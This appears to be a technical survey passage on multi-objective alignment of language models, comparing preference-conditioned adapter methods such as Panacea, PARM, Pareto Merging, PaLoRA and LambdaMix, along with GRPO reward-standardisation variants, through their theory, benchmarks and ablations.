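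This advantage disappears if the model can choose randomly between A and B, because C was Pareto optimal only among the three fixed policies. A model that answers like A half the time and like B the other half has mean scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate C. Other odds give the other points on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and C lies below that line.

The same argument works in general. Any two policies can be mixed at random in any proportion, and the mixture's mean rewards are the weighted average of the two policies' mean rewards. The set of achievable mean rewards is therefore convex (it has no dents), and every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set has the highest weighted sum for some λ. Language models already choose their words at random, so they can represent such mixtures in principle.

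The two rules still differ when mixtures are allowed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows with a similar example that weighted sums cannot single out a point between the ends of a straight stretch of the front. At λ = (0.5, 0.5), every mixture of A and B has a weighted sum of 0.5, so they all tie. At (0.6, 0.4), the weighted sum is highest when A is played every time, whereas Tchebycheff scalarisation picks the mixture that plays A 60% of the time, where both weighted shortfalls are 0.24. Under Tchebycheff scalarisation, the share of A always equals its weight in this example, so the weights control the mixture directly.

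A KL penalty makes the weighted sum switch only slightly less abruptly. If the reference model plays A and B equally often, the ideal policy plays A with probability σ((λ_1 − λ_2)/β), where σ is the logistic function. At β = 0.02, the value Zhong and colleagues used for RLHF, this probability is already 99% at λ = (0.55, 0.45).

A user might not want a coin flip, since a mean score of (0.5, 0.5) could describe an assistant that fully answers half of all dangerous requests and refuses the other half. For RLHF, Zhong and colleagues apply the Tchebycheff rule to each response separately before averaging. Every response from the coin-flip policy then has a value of −0.5 and every response from C has −0.3, so C wins again although its mean scores are lower. A user who asked for a balance would probably also prefer C.

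The Tchebycheff rule is hard to apply when the ideal point is unknown. For DPO and supervised fine-tuning, z = 0 works because both maximise the logarithm of a probability, which cannot exceed zero. A reward model has no obvious maximum, so Zhong and colleagues found the rule less suitable for RLHF. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning policies that take a preference vector as input, used a moving estimate of the ideal point. On its highly non-convex fronts, a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule gave the most robust hypervolumes.

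### The theorem and its premises

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, with either rule, "for almost every preference". The theorem has two premises:

- For every λ, the adapted model can reach the maximum of the combined objective at that λ.
- The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

The proof for weighted sums starts from the assumption that the model can represent every distribution, including random mixtures. The set of achievable scores is then convex, so weighted sums can reach the whole front. Training maximises the average of the combined objective over all λ. Since the model can reach the maximum at every λ, the average is highest only when it reaches that maximum at almost every λ.

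Zhong and colleagues call both of the theorem's premises easy to satisfy, but the one about reaching the maximum assumes that a single adapter, with one direction per objective in each matrix, can be optimal at every weighting at once. Whether it can is the open question about Panacea. A prompt-conditioned policy that satisfied the same premises would have the same guarantee, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer singular values.

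The two-parameter example from Bone Soups shows how the premise can fail. The best value of y there is (λ_1 − 4λ_2)/(λ_1 + 4λ_2), which follows a curve as λ changes, whereas a model whose parameters are linear in λ has to follow a straight line. Training on uniformly drawn weightings finds the best line, y = (3λ_1 − 13λ_2)/11. The last two columns give the shortfall from the best possible weighted reward:

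| λ | Best y | Rewarded Soups | Best jointly trained line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | −0.26 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | −0.81 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0.13 |

Averaged over all weightings, joint training cuts the shortfall from 0.51 to 0.05 with the same straight-line form. The model still doesn't reach the whole front, and it is now worse at the ends. Drawing extreme weightings more often, as Zhong and colleagues did, would move some of the error back toward the middle. A real network has far more than two parameters, so its shortfall could be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't help to estimate it.

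No low-rank adapter on a frozen network can represent every distribution, so the premise that it can is false if taken literally. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the low-rank design may not suit some tasks, and suggest a higher rank for more complex problems.

The convexity step also has a gap. The proof assumes, for all three training methods, that a coin-flip policy's score is the average of the two policies' scores. This is true of mean reward, but the other objectives involve logarithms of probabilities, which don't average this way. For supervised fine-tuning and the KL penalty, the theorem is safe because the mixture scores at least as well as the average. For DPO, the mixture can score below the average. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses equal probability. Two policies both give the preferred response a probability of 0.1, but give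 the rejected one 0.01 and 0.9. Their DPO scores are −0.10 and −2.30, which average −1.20, while the half-and-half mixture scores −1.71. The proof for weighted sums therefore doesn't cover DPO as it stands.

When part of the front is straight, a model can be optimal for "almost every preference" without covering the whole front. In the example with A and B, a model that answered like B below a weight of 0.5 and like A above it would be optimal at every λ but would reach only the two ends of the front.

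### The 2024 experiments

The main experiments used BeaverTails, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhong and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. They avoided the chat versions because safety training had made those hard to steer toward answering hazardous requests.

The trained model refused to explain how a car can be stolen when the helpfulness weight was 0. At 0.25 it gave a vague list of methods, and at higher weights it added detail and then advice on preventing theft. Most of the change in this example came in the first quarter of the range.

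The table compares Panacea with Rewarded Soups, using the weighted sum throughout. The style tasks used Llama 3 8B and objectives such as being humorous, philosophical, formal or concise:

| Objectives | Model and training | Hypervolume, Rewarded Soups | Hypervolume, Panacea | Inner product, Rewarded Soups | Inner product, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1, RLHF | 517 | 915 | 11.26 | 14.27 |
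| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, RLHF | 519 | 840 | 8.59 | 14.68 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.639 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.641 | 0.653 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 | 5.37 | 9.19 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Three styles | Llama 3, supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
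| Four styles | Llama 3, supervised | 0.14 | 0.38 | −0.65 | −0.43 |
| Five styles | Llama 3, supervised | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.66 | −0.42 |
| Ten styles | Llama 3, supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.66 | −0.47 |

With RLHF, Panacea outperformed Rewarded Soups by a large margin. In the three-objective task, most of Rewarded Soups' 21 settings clustered in one corner of the score space, while Panacea's spread out evenly. Panacea's advantage also held across three random seeds with Llama 2 on the two-objective task, but the other experiments used only one seed each.

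With DPO, the two methods nearly tied. Each score is an accuracy, the share of labelled test pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response. With Llama 1, the inner products correspond to a weighted accuracy of about 64% for Panacea and 63% for the soup, where guessing would give 50%. With one seed, that difference could easily be noise. Panacea trained with the Tchebycheff rule had a hypervolume of 0.317 on the same task, slightly below the soup's 0.319. These tests involve no generated text, so they don't show how the models would respond to a user.

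Two features of the comparison may have made Rewarded Soups look weaker than it is. The soup used the same hyperparameters as Panacea, including a learning rate of 0.002 for RLHF, which is high and can push the specialists apart, while averaging works best when they stay close together. Zhong and colleagues also averaged the specialists' left, diagonal and right matrices separately before multiplying them. As with ordinary adapters, this creates cross terms between factors that were never trained together, and the problem is worse with three factors than with two. In an equal mixture of two specialists, their own updates get a quarter of the total weight and the cross terms get the rest. The cross terms do little harm if the specialists' factors have stayed similar, but the published results don't separate any harm they do from the benefit of joint training.

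### Eleven separate models

For Llama 1 with RLHF, Zhong and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the eleven weightings. Researchers commonly treat the performance of such a set as the upper limit for a conditioned policy, since each model is trained for only one weighting. Panacea's Pareto front was nevertheless better and smoother than that of the separate models.

At any fixed λ, Panacea's update has rank 10 at most, and the eleven separate models had rank 9, so they could have represented nearly the same solutions. Their lower scores must therefore come mainly from how training went. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Panacea benefits from transfer between the objectives, because what it learns at one weighting carries over to the others. That is possible, but with one seed and shared hyperparameters it is hard to tell. The result is good evidence that one conditioned model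 can compete with eleven separate ones, but weaker evidence that conditioning makes a model better. When Karouzos and Aletras retested Panacea on newer models in 2026, with a much lower learning rate, it barely improved on the untrained base model, as a later section describes.

### Ten objectives

In the style tasks, Llama 3 itself generated the training data by answering the same instructions in different styles, such as humorous or philosophical. The score for each style is the negative of the model's loss on held-out answers in that style.

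Panacea's hypervolume with ten styles was about twelve times the soup's, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that its advantage grows with the number of objectives. Much of that growth comes from hypervolume itself, which compounds a lead across objectives. If one method's scores are 28% further from the reference point than another's on every axis, its hypervolume is 1.28 times as large with one objective but about 12 times as large with ten. Converted this way, Panacea's lead per axis was about 20% with three styles, 28% with four, 33% with five and 28% with ten, though the last figure is rough because 0.01 has only one significant digit. The per-axis lead held up well as objectives were added, but it did not keep growing.

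The averaging method also matters more here. Of the 715 weightings in the ten-style test, 210 give four styles a weight of 0.25 each. For these, the averaging rule above gives the four specialists' own updates together only a sixteenth of the total weight.

Supervised training of a single model took longer with more objectives. On eight GPUs, it took 3 hours 35 minutes for three styles and 11 hours 8 minutes for ten, a little over an hour per style, because each style adds its own 50,000 examples. With RLHF, adding conciseness to helpfulness and harmlessness took no extra time, because all the rewards score the same responses.

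### Where Rewarded Soups did better

Zhong and colleagues also measured how evenly each method's results were spread. Sparsity is based on the squared distances between neighbouring results, and spacing is the standard deviation of each result's distance to its nearest neighbour. Lower is better for both. With Llama 2 and RLHF, Rewarded Soups did better than Panacea on both measures, with a sparsity of 890 against 5,333 and a spacing of 90 against 276. It also had lower spacing in both tests that combined helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, though the difference with RLHF was small (65.15 against 65.78).

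These results are only weak evidence against Panacea, because a model that gave identical scores at every λ would get a perfect zero on both measures, and a short front looks evenly spread for the same reason. The results do show that Panacea's settings were sometimes unevenly spaced, so the same change in λ could have a large effect in one part of the range and a small one in another.

### Ablations

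The learned scale was essential. When Zhong and colleagues replaced it with fixed values from 1 down to 0.00001, each gave a much worse front.

The choice of layers mattered less. Adapting only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers, or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting the whole network. Adapting only the last ten layers was worse, which fits the poor results of CLP's last-layer version. In both cases, λ enters after the network has done most of its processing.

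Zhong and colleagues also tested weights far outside the training range by multiplying λ by a constant. Panacea still wrote readable, appropriate responses when λ was eight times too large. The soup's responses became unreadable when its update was also made eight times larger, by doubling each of its three factors. But this scaled the soup's whole update, whereas multiplying λ scaled only the preference part of Panacea's update and left the shared part alone. The test shows that the shared part keeps the model stable, and it suggests that much of what Panacea learns doesn't depend on λ. The reward distributions also suggest this, since both rewards rose above their starting levels at every weighting.

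The model learned harmlessness quickly and helpfulness later, and only then filled in the rest of the Pareto front. Zhong and colleagues suggested that sampling λ according to how fast each objective is improving could speed up training, but they didn't test this.

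## Letting the weights set a small matrix inside the adapter: PARM and Pareto Merging

PARM and Pareto Merging relax Panacea's limit of one direction per objective in each weight matrix. They place a small square matrix C, the core, between the two thin matrices of an ordinary adapter and compute its entries from λ:

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,C(\lambda)\,A=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}c_{ij}(\lambda)\,b_ia_j^{\top}$$

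Each row $a_j^{\top}$ of $A$ measures one feature of the input, and each column $b_i$ of $B$ is one direction that the adapter can add to the output. The entry $c_{ij}$ sets how strongly feature $j$ contributes to the output along direction $i$.

In the singular-value design, the core is diagonal, so each feature affects only the direction with the same index. At rank 4, λ could change at most 4 entries of a diagonal core, compared with 16 in a full core. Panacea lets λ change only one entry per objective.

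Suppose feature 1 responds to dangerous requests, direction 1 pushes the model toward refusing, and direction 2 pushes it toward adding a warning. With a diagonal core, λ can only make the refusals stronger or weaker, whereas with a full core it can also lower c_11 and raise c_21 so that the same feature triggers a warning instead.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *PARM* that the r² products $b_ia_j^{\top}$ are linearly independent, and conclude that BCA is more expressive than BA. For any single λ, BCA is no more expressive, because an ordinary adapter could use BC in place of B. The full core C helps only because the same B and A are shared across every λ.

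### PARM's adapter

PARM stands for "preference-aware autoregressive reward model". Its adapter has a part that is the same for every user and a part that depends on λ:

$$B\,C(\lambda)\,A=B_1C_1A_1+B_2\,C_2(\lambda)\,A_2,\qquad C_2(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_iC_2^{(i)}$$

Each objective has its own core matrix $C_2^{(i)}$, and $C_2$ is the average of these matrices weighted by $\lambda$. Both parts have rank 4 by default. Panacea's adapter is the special case where $C_1$ is diagonal and $C_2 = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma\lambda_1, \ldots, \gamma\lambda_m)$, with a learned scale $\gamma$.

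The weights therefore still change linearly with λ, as in Panacea. With two objectives, the 16 entries of C_2 move along one straight line. With the full core, the two ends of that line can differ by a rank-4 update in each matrix, compared with rank 2 for Panacea.

Each extra objective also adds few parameters. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and two objectives, the adapter has 65,584 trainable parameters, and each further objective adds 16, compared with 8,192 for Panacea. But all the objectives share the same four features and four directions, which could become a constraint when there are many. Lin and colleagues tested at most three objectives.

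### Scoring and steering each token

Lin and colleagues leave the assistant frozen and put the adapter in a second language model, which acts as a reward model. An ordinary reward model scores complete responses, so it is of little use for choosing the next token. Scoring a half-finished response is often inaccurate, and finishing a response for every candidate token is slow. PARM builds on GenARM, an earlier method in which the reward model is itself a language model and the reward is a sum of its log-probabilities:

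$$R(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

Every token therefore has its own score as soon as the assistant considers it.

PARM trains on stored pairs of responses, using a loss like DPO's but without a reference model. At each step, it draws a random λ and minimises the λ-weighted sum of the objectives' losses, as Panacea does with DPO.

When the assistant generates text, its next-token probabilities are multiplied by those of the reward model:

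$$p(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\pi_{\theta(\lambda)}(y_t|x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a user asks a hazardous question and the only possible first tokens are "Sure" and "Sorry". The table uses invented probabilities and β = 1:

| Weight on helpfulness | Frozen model (Sure, Sorry) | Reward model (Sure, Sorry) | Combined (Sure, Sorry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.90, 0.10 |
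| 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.31, 0.69 |

In the second row the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and dividing each by their total of 0.26 gives 0.31 and 0.69. A smaller β gives the reward model more influence. At β = 0.5 its probabilities are squared, and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.95.

With several objectives, GenARM trains a separate reward model for each and combines them all at every token:

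$$p(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi_{\theta_i}(y_t|x,y_{<t})^{\lambda_i/\beta}$$

As in a rewarded soup, training does not test how the m reward models behave when combined. PARM replaces them with a single reward model trained at many weightings of the objectives.

### How well PARM steers

The main test used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose response pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both the frozen assistant and the reward model started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following version of LLaMA. The comparison included multi-objective decoding (MOD), which mixes the predictions of separately trained specialist models at each token.

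Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, a different team from the one behind Bone Soups, reran the test with a successor to PARM. The table gives both sets of results:

| Method | Hypervolume, 2025 | Hypervolume, 2026 rerun | Inner product, 2025 | Inner product, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 68.54 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
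| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | 129.16 | – | 3.58 |

PARM's lead over GenARM in hypervolume shrank only slightly, from 14% in the original to 12% in the rerun. Its lead in inner product fell from 1.79 points to 0.97, mostly because GenARM did much better in the rerun. The 223.8% increase that Lin and colleagues report for the original inner-product gap means little because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. They trained PARM for two passes through the data and GenARM's reward models for one, so extra training may explain part of the gap.

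In one example, a user asked how to commit insurance fraud without being caught. The guided model listed ways to cheat when all the weight was on helpfulness, but refused and suggested legal ways to save money when all the weight was on harmlessness. At equal weights, it gave steps for reducing "the risk of getting caught", starting with making only accurate, documented claims. The weights controlled the response less closely when another user asked how to embarrass someone in public. With a weight of 0.7 on harmlessness, the model advised against it but still listed several ways to do it.

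An ablation compared the full core with Panacea's diagonal one at a similar number of parameters:

| Adapter in the reward model | Hypervolume | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values set by λ, rank 8 | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| Full core, all of it dependent on λ, rank 8 | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| Full core, rank 4 shared and rank 4 dependent on λ | 113.38 | 2.59 |

The last design beat the singular-value design on both measures. However, PARM's hypervolume changed by 4.4 between the 2025 test and the rerun, which also used a shorter response limit, so the 2.6 difference in hypervolume between the first two rows is too small to rely on. The gain in inner product is clearer evidence that the full core follows λ more closely.

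Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's λ-dependent part mixes the features of different objectives. UniARM keeps the shared part but replaces the λ-dependent part with a scale and a shift for each output of the layer, computed from a λ-weighted mix of embeddings of text describing the objectives. It also adds a loss on pairs labelled by the weighted sum of the rewards. Without that loss it still reached a hypervolume of 123.53, so most of the improvement came from the new adapter. The higher score is consistent with the explanation about mixed features but doesn't test it directly. It does show that a full core is not the best use of this many parameters.

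### Small reward models and larger assistants

Because the assistant stays frozen, the reward model can be much smaller. The table compares GenARM and PARM in three such tests, the last of them by Xie and colleagues:

| Reward model | Frozen model | Objectives | Hypervolume, GenARM | Hypervolume, PARM | Inner product, GenARM | Inner product, PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Alpaca-65B | 2 | 114.76 | 121.73 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
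| TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 2 7B chat | 3 | 44.38 | 82.12 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Tulu 2 13B | 3 | 97.37 | 119.16 | 1.07 | 1.21 |

The three-objective tests added humour to helpfulness and harmlessness. PARM's 85% lead in hypervolume with TinyLlama corresponds to about 23% on each axis. With the larger Tulu models, the lead on each axis was about 7%, similar to that in the two-objective test on Alpaca-7B.

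PARM saves training but adds computation during generation. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that it needs two forward passes per token, one through the guiding model and one through the model being guided. With TinyLlama guiding Llama 2 7B, generating 512 tokens took 38.96 seconds with PARM and 48.39 seconds with GenARM's three reward models. With Tulu 2 7B guiding the 13B model, 128 tokens took 8.69 seconds with PARM and 18.61 seconds with GenARM.

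These timings don't include the frozen model on its own, but the difference between using one reward model and three gives a rough estimate of how much time each adds. Each reward model takes about 12% of PARM's generation time in the first case and 57% in the second. Guidance therefore adds fairly little time when the reward model is much smaller than the assistant, but otherwise it can more than double the time per token. Adapters inside the assistant, such as those of Karouzos and Aletras, avoid this extra time because they need no reward model during generation.

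The two models must also use the same vocabulary, because the formula multiplies their probabilities token by token. The assistant's weights can stay private, but whoever runs PARM needs the assistant's next-token probabilities.

### Pareto Merging

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, had already used λ-weighted core matrices for a different purpose, and Chen and Kwok presented the method at the ICML conference in 2025. They start with K models that other people have fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, each for its own task. If V_k is the difference between specialist k and the pre-trained weights θ_0, the merged model is

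$$\theta(\lambda)=\theta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_kV_k+B\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_kC_k\Big)A$$

The first two terms form a single ordinary merged model with fixed coefficients c_k. The last term is a small correction that depends on λ. After merging, the developer can discard the specialists and keep only the merged model, the two thin matrices and K cores.

Learning the correction takes one optimisation run without labelled data. At each step, the method draws a λ, combines the K objectives with a smoothed Tchebycheff rule, and updates A, B and the cores. Chen and Kwok tried two kinds of objective:

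- The data-free version measures the squared distance between the merged weights and a scaled copy of each specialist.
- The other version uses unlabelled examples from each task and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident. Confidence tends to go with accuracy. This version also learns the coefficients c_k.

For two image classifiers at rank 16, the result had 114.0 million parameters, compared with 226.7 million for a rewarded soup, which has to keep both specialists. The saving would matter less if the specialists were adapters, which are already small.

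The data-free version also gave much better trade-offs than the soup, perhaps partly because it applies larger updates. The best compromises between squared distances to several points are averages of those points, so this version in effect learns a compressed soup of the scaled specialists. At equal weights it applies 0.7 of each specialist's update, a value Chen and Kwok chose using validation data, while a soup applies 0.5.

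### What the merging tests covered

Apart from a toy problem with a 6 by 6 matrix, Chen and Kwok's experiments in the preprint all used image encoders fine-tuned for up to eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, car models and textures. They left large language models to future work.

With eight tasks and unlabelled data, Pareto Merging averaged 84.9% accuracy at equal weights, compared with 80.1% for AdaMerging, the single-model method it extended. Giving half the weight to the task under test raised the average only to 85.5%, and it lowered accuracy on the texture task from 66.7% to 64.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra trainable parameters rather than from the user's choice of λ.

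Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *From Parameter to Representation*, went further and put all the weight on one task at a time. Their own method leaves the merged weights alone and applies a λ-dependent linear correction to the model's final representation of the image. Average accuracies on the task under test were:

| Weight on the task under test | Pareto Merging | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
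| One eighth | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| One half | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| All | 82.7% | 88.6% |

The worst case for Pareto Merging was classifying car models, where accuracy fell from 74.2% at equal weights to 59.9% when cars had all the weight. The entropy objective may be the cause, because a model can also lower its entropy by being confidently wrong, and no other task counteracts this when cars have all the weight. Too little training at extreme weights is an unlikely cause, since Chen and Kwok's sampling distribution gives a single task more than 0.9 of the weight in over a fifth of draws. The correction by Wu and colleagues also took less compute, at 0.056 GPU hours for eight tasks against 2.00 for Pareto Merging.

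The entropy objective would work poorly for helpfulness or harmlessness, since a language model can be equally confident in a good answer and a bad one. The data-free version needs only the specialists' weights, so a developer could apply it to language models trained on different rewards.

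## One low-rank adapter per objective, trained together: PaLoRA and LambdaMix

PaLoRA and LambdaMix give each objective its own complete low-rank adapter and train the adapters together, whereas PARM and Pareto Merging make all the objectives share the same few features and directions. A rewarded soup also has one adapter per objective, but trains each one separately. CLP trains the mixture, but it copies full weight matrices.

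*Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduced PaLoRA for image and robotics models. In November 2026, Karouzos and Aletras adapted the design to reinforcement learning for language models and called the result LambdaMix.

### PaLoRA: adapters for supervised tasks

PaLoRA trains one network on several labelled tasks, such as identifying the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are. Each layer uses its ordinary weight matrix plus the λ-weighted sum of the tasks' adapters, and the tasks' losses are weighted by the same λ. The design comes from PaMaL, an earlier method by Dimitriadis and colleagues, which keeps a full copy of the network for every task and averages the copies, much like the full version of CLP.

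When PaLoRA starts from an untrained network, training also updates the main weight matrices. These are used at every λ, so they can learn what is useful for all the tasks while the adapters learn the differences. A test on pairs of handwritten digits supports this division. Setting λ to (−1, 1), which subtracts the first task's adapter, badly damaged performance on the first task but affected the second much less. The main weights were not usable alone, which isn't surprising, since the network was always trained with its adapters.

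Dimitriadis and colleagues also changed how training chooses λ. With random draws, two weightings in a row may both lie near (1, 0), which starves the second task, or they may jump from one end to the other, which changes the network abruptly. PaLoRA instead runs every batch under a fixed set of evenly spaced weightings and adds up the losses. These weightings all start at the centre and move outward:

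$$\lambda_i(\tau)=\frac{\tilde\lambda_i^{\,\tau/Q}}{\sum_k\tilde\lambda_k^{\,\tau/Q}}$$

Here $\tilde\lambda$ is one of the evenly spaced weightings, τ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and Q sets the speed of the schedule. For $\tilde\lambda$ = (0.8, 0.2), an exponent of 0 gives (0.5, 0.5), an exponent of 1 gives (0.8, 0.2) and an exponent of 2 gives (0.94, 0.06). The schedule is based on the idea that networks learn general features first and specialise later. On the digits task, random draws could reach a high hypervolume, but the number of non-dominated settings fluctuated during training, whereas that number stayed steady with the fixed schedule.

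On CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, PaLoRA scored 71.1 on segmentation (higher is better) and had a relative depth error of 51.3, compared with 70.4 and 54.5 for PaMaL. PaLoRA added 4.2% to the network's parameters, while PaMaL added 100%. Networks trained for one task at a time still had a much lower depth error, at 38.6. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks, PaLoRA scored 38.3 on segmentation with 6.3% more parameters, while PaMaL scored 33.9 with 200% more. These results are averages over three training runs.

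The experiment closest to language model fine-tuning started from a network that had already learned both CityScapes tasks and trained only the adapters. Five epochs, or 5% of the original training budget, were enough to produce a range of trade-offs between the tasks instead of a single one. None of this involved language or reinforcement learning.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

PaLoRA trains on labelled tasks, so it can compute each loss directly from the right answers. LambdaMix trains a language model on rewards, which requires the model to write responses and learn from their scores, and it does this with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek.

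GRPO is a variant of PPO, the algorithm behind MAESTRO, but does without the value head and its predicted scores. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers a maths question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If all four answers were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that question.

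Every token in a response gets the response's advantage. For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability too far on the strength of one response. LambdaMix sets the limits at 0.80 and 1.28. However, each response in LambdaMix contributes to only one update, so ρ should stay close to 1 and the clip should rarely matter. A KL penalty with a strength of 0.2 keeps the policy near the base model.

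Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra influence to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.47, but if four in eight are right, each gets only 0.94. The division also magnifies noise in the rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the lower limit on the error of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a prompt with a tenth of the reward variance has a limit ten times as high.

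### Standardising each reward before weighting

The obvious way to use GRPO with several rewards is to compute the advantage of their sum, but *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sum mostly follows whichever reward varies more. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by that of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

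They saw the consequences in English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the sum of the two rewards eventually stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased the English instead, which earned a readability score of 0.99.

Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by standardising each reward within the group and adding the results. If two rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its scale. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this version's translations beat the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for plain GRPO.

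A few months later, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reached the same rule by starting from a different problem. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2 because the better response satisfied two requirements instead of one. Standardising the rewards separately gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case.

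GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) adds weights and one more step, and LambdaMix uses it with λ as the weights:

$$\tilde R_{j,i}=\frac{R_{j,i}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},\qquad U_i=\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j\tilde R_{j,i},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{U_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

R_{j,i} is the score of response i on objective j, and μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of that objective's scores within the group. The last step standardises the weighted sums across all groups in the batch.

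The following group of four responses has helpfulness scores with a wide range and harmlessness scores between 0 and 1. The weights are λ = (0.5, 0.5):

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage from the raw weighted sum | Standardised helpfulness | Standardised harmlessness | Weighted sum U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.2 | +1.03 | +1.10 | −1.16 | −0.03 |
| B | 7 | 0.8 | +0.64 | +0.55 | +1.16 | +0.85 |
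| C | 3 | 0.4 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | −1.09 | −1.10 | +0.39 | −0.35 |

The raw sum ranks the responses in the same order as helpfulness alone, and training pushes hardest toward A, the least harmless response. Standardising each reward separately makes A's helpfulness and harmfulness cancel out, and training pushes toward B instead. A scores higher than B under the raw sum whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.23, but with standardised rewards the weight must be above 0.81.

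Each group's weighted sums already average zero, so the batch step in effect divides them all by one number, which doesn't change the order of the responses. The division helps a conditioned policy when two rewards conflict, because their standardised scores partly cancel at balanced weightings. With a correlation of −0.8, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1 at λ = (1, 0) but only 0.32 at (0.5, 0.5). LambdaMix uses one λ for all the responses in an update, so dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes updates at balanced weightings about as strong as those at the extremes.

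The drawback is that λ no longer weights the raw rewards. Karouzos and Aletras point out that σ_j changes from group to group, so the updates needn't maximise any fixed weighted sum. A weight of 0.5 means equal influence within each group of responses. The formula for the ideal policy under linear scalarisation no longer applies exactly.

GDPO trains a policy for one set of weights and takes no λ at inference. On a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, it reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found that standardisation doesn't make the weights reliable. In a maths task with a limit on response length, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, with the weight on correctness fixed at 1, changed the share of overlong responses on a set of competition problems by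 no more than 1.3 percentage points. The length limit was much easier to satisfy than correctness, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened it.

### One LambdaMix update

LambdaMix freezes the base model and adds one adapter per objective to each chosen matrix:

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_iB_iA_i$$

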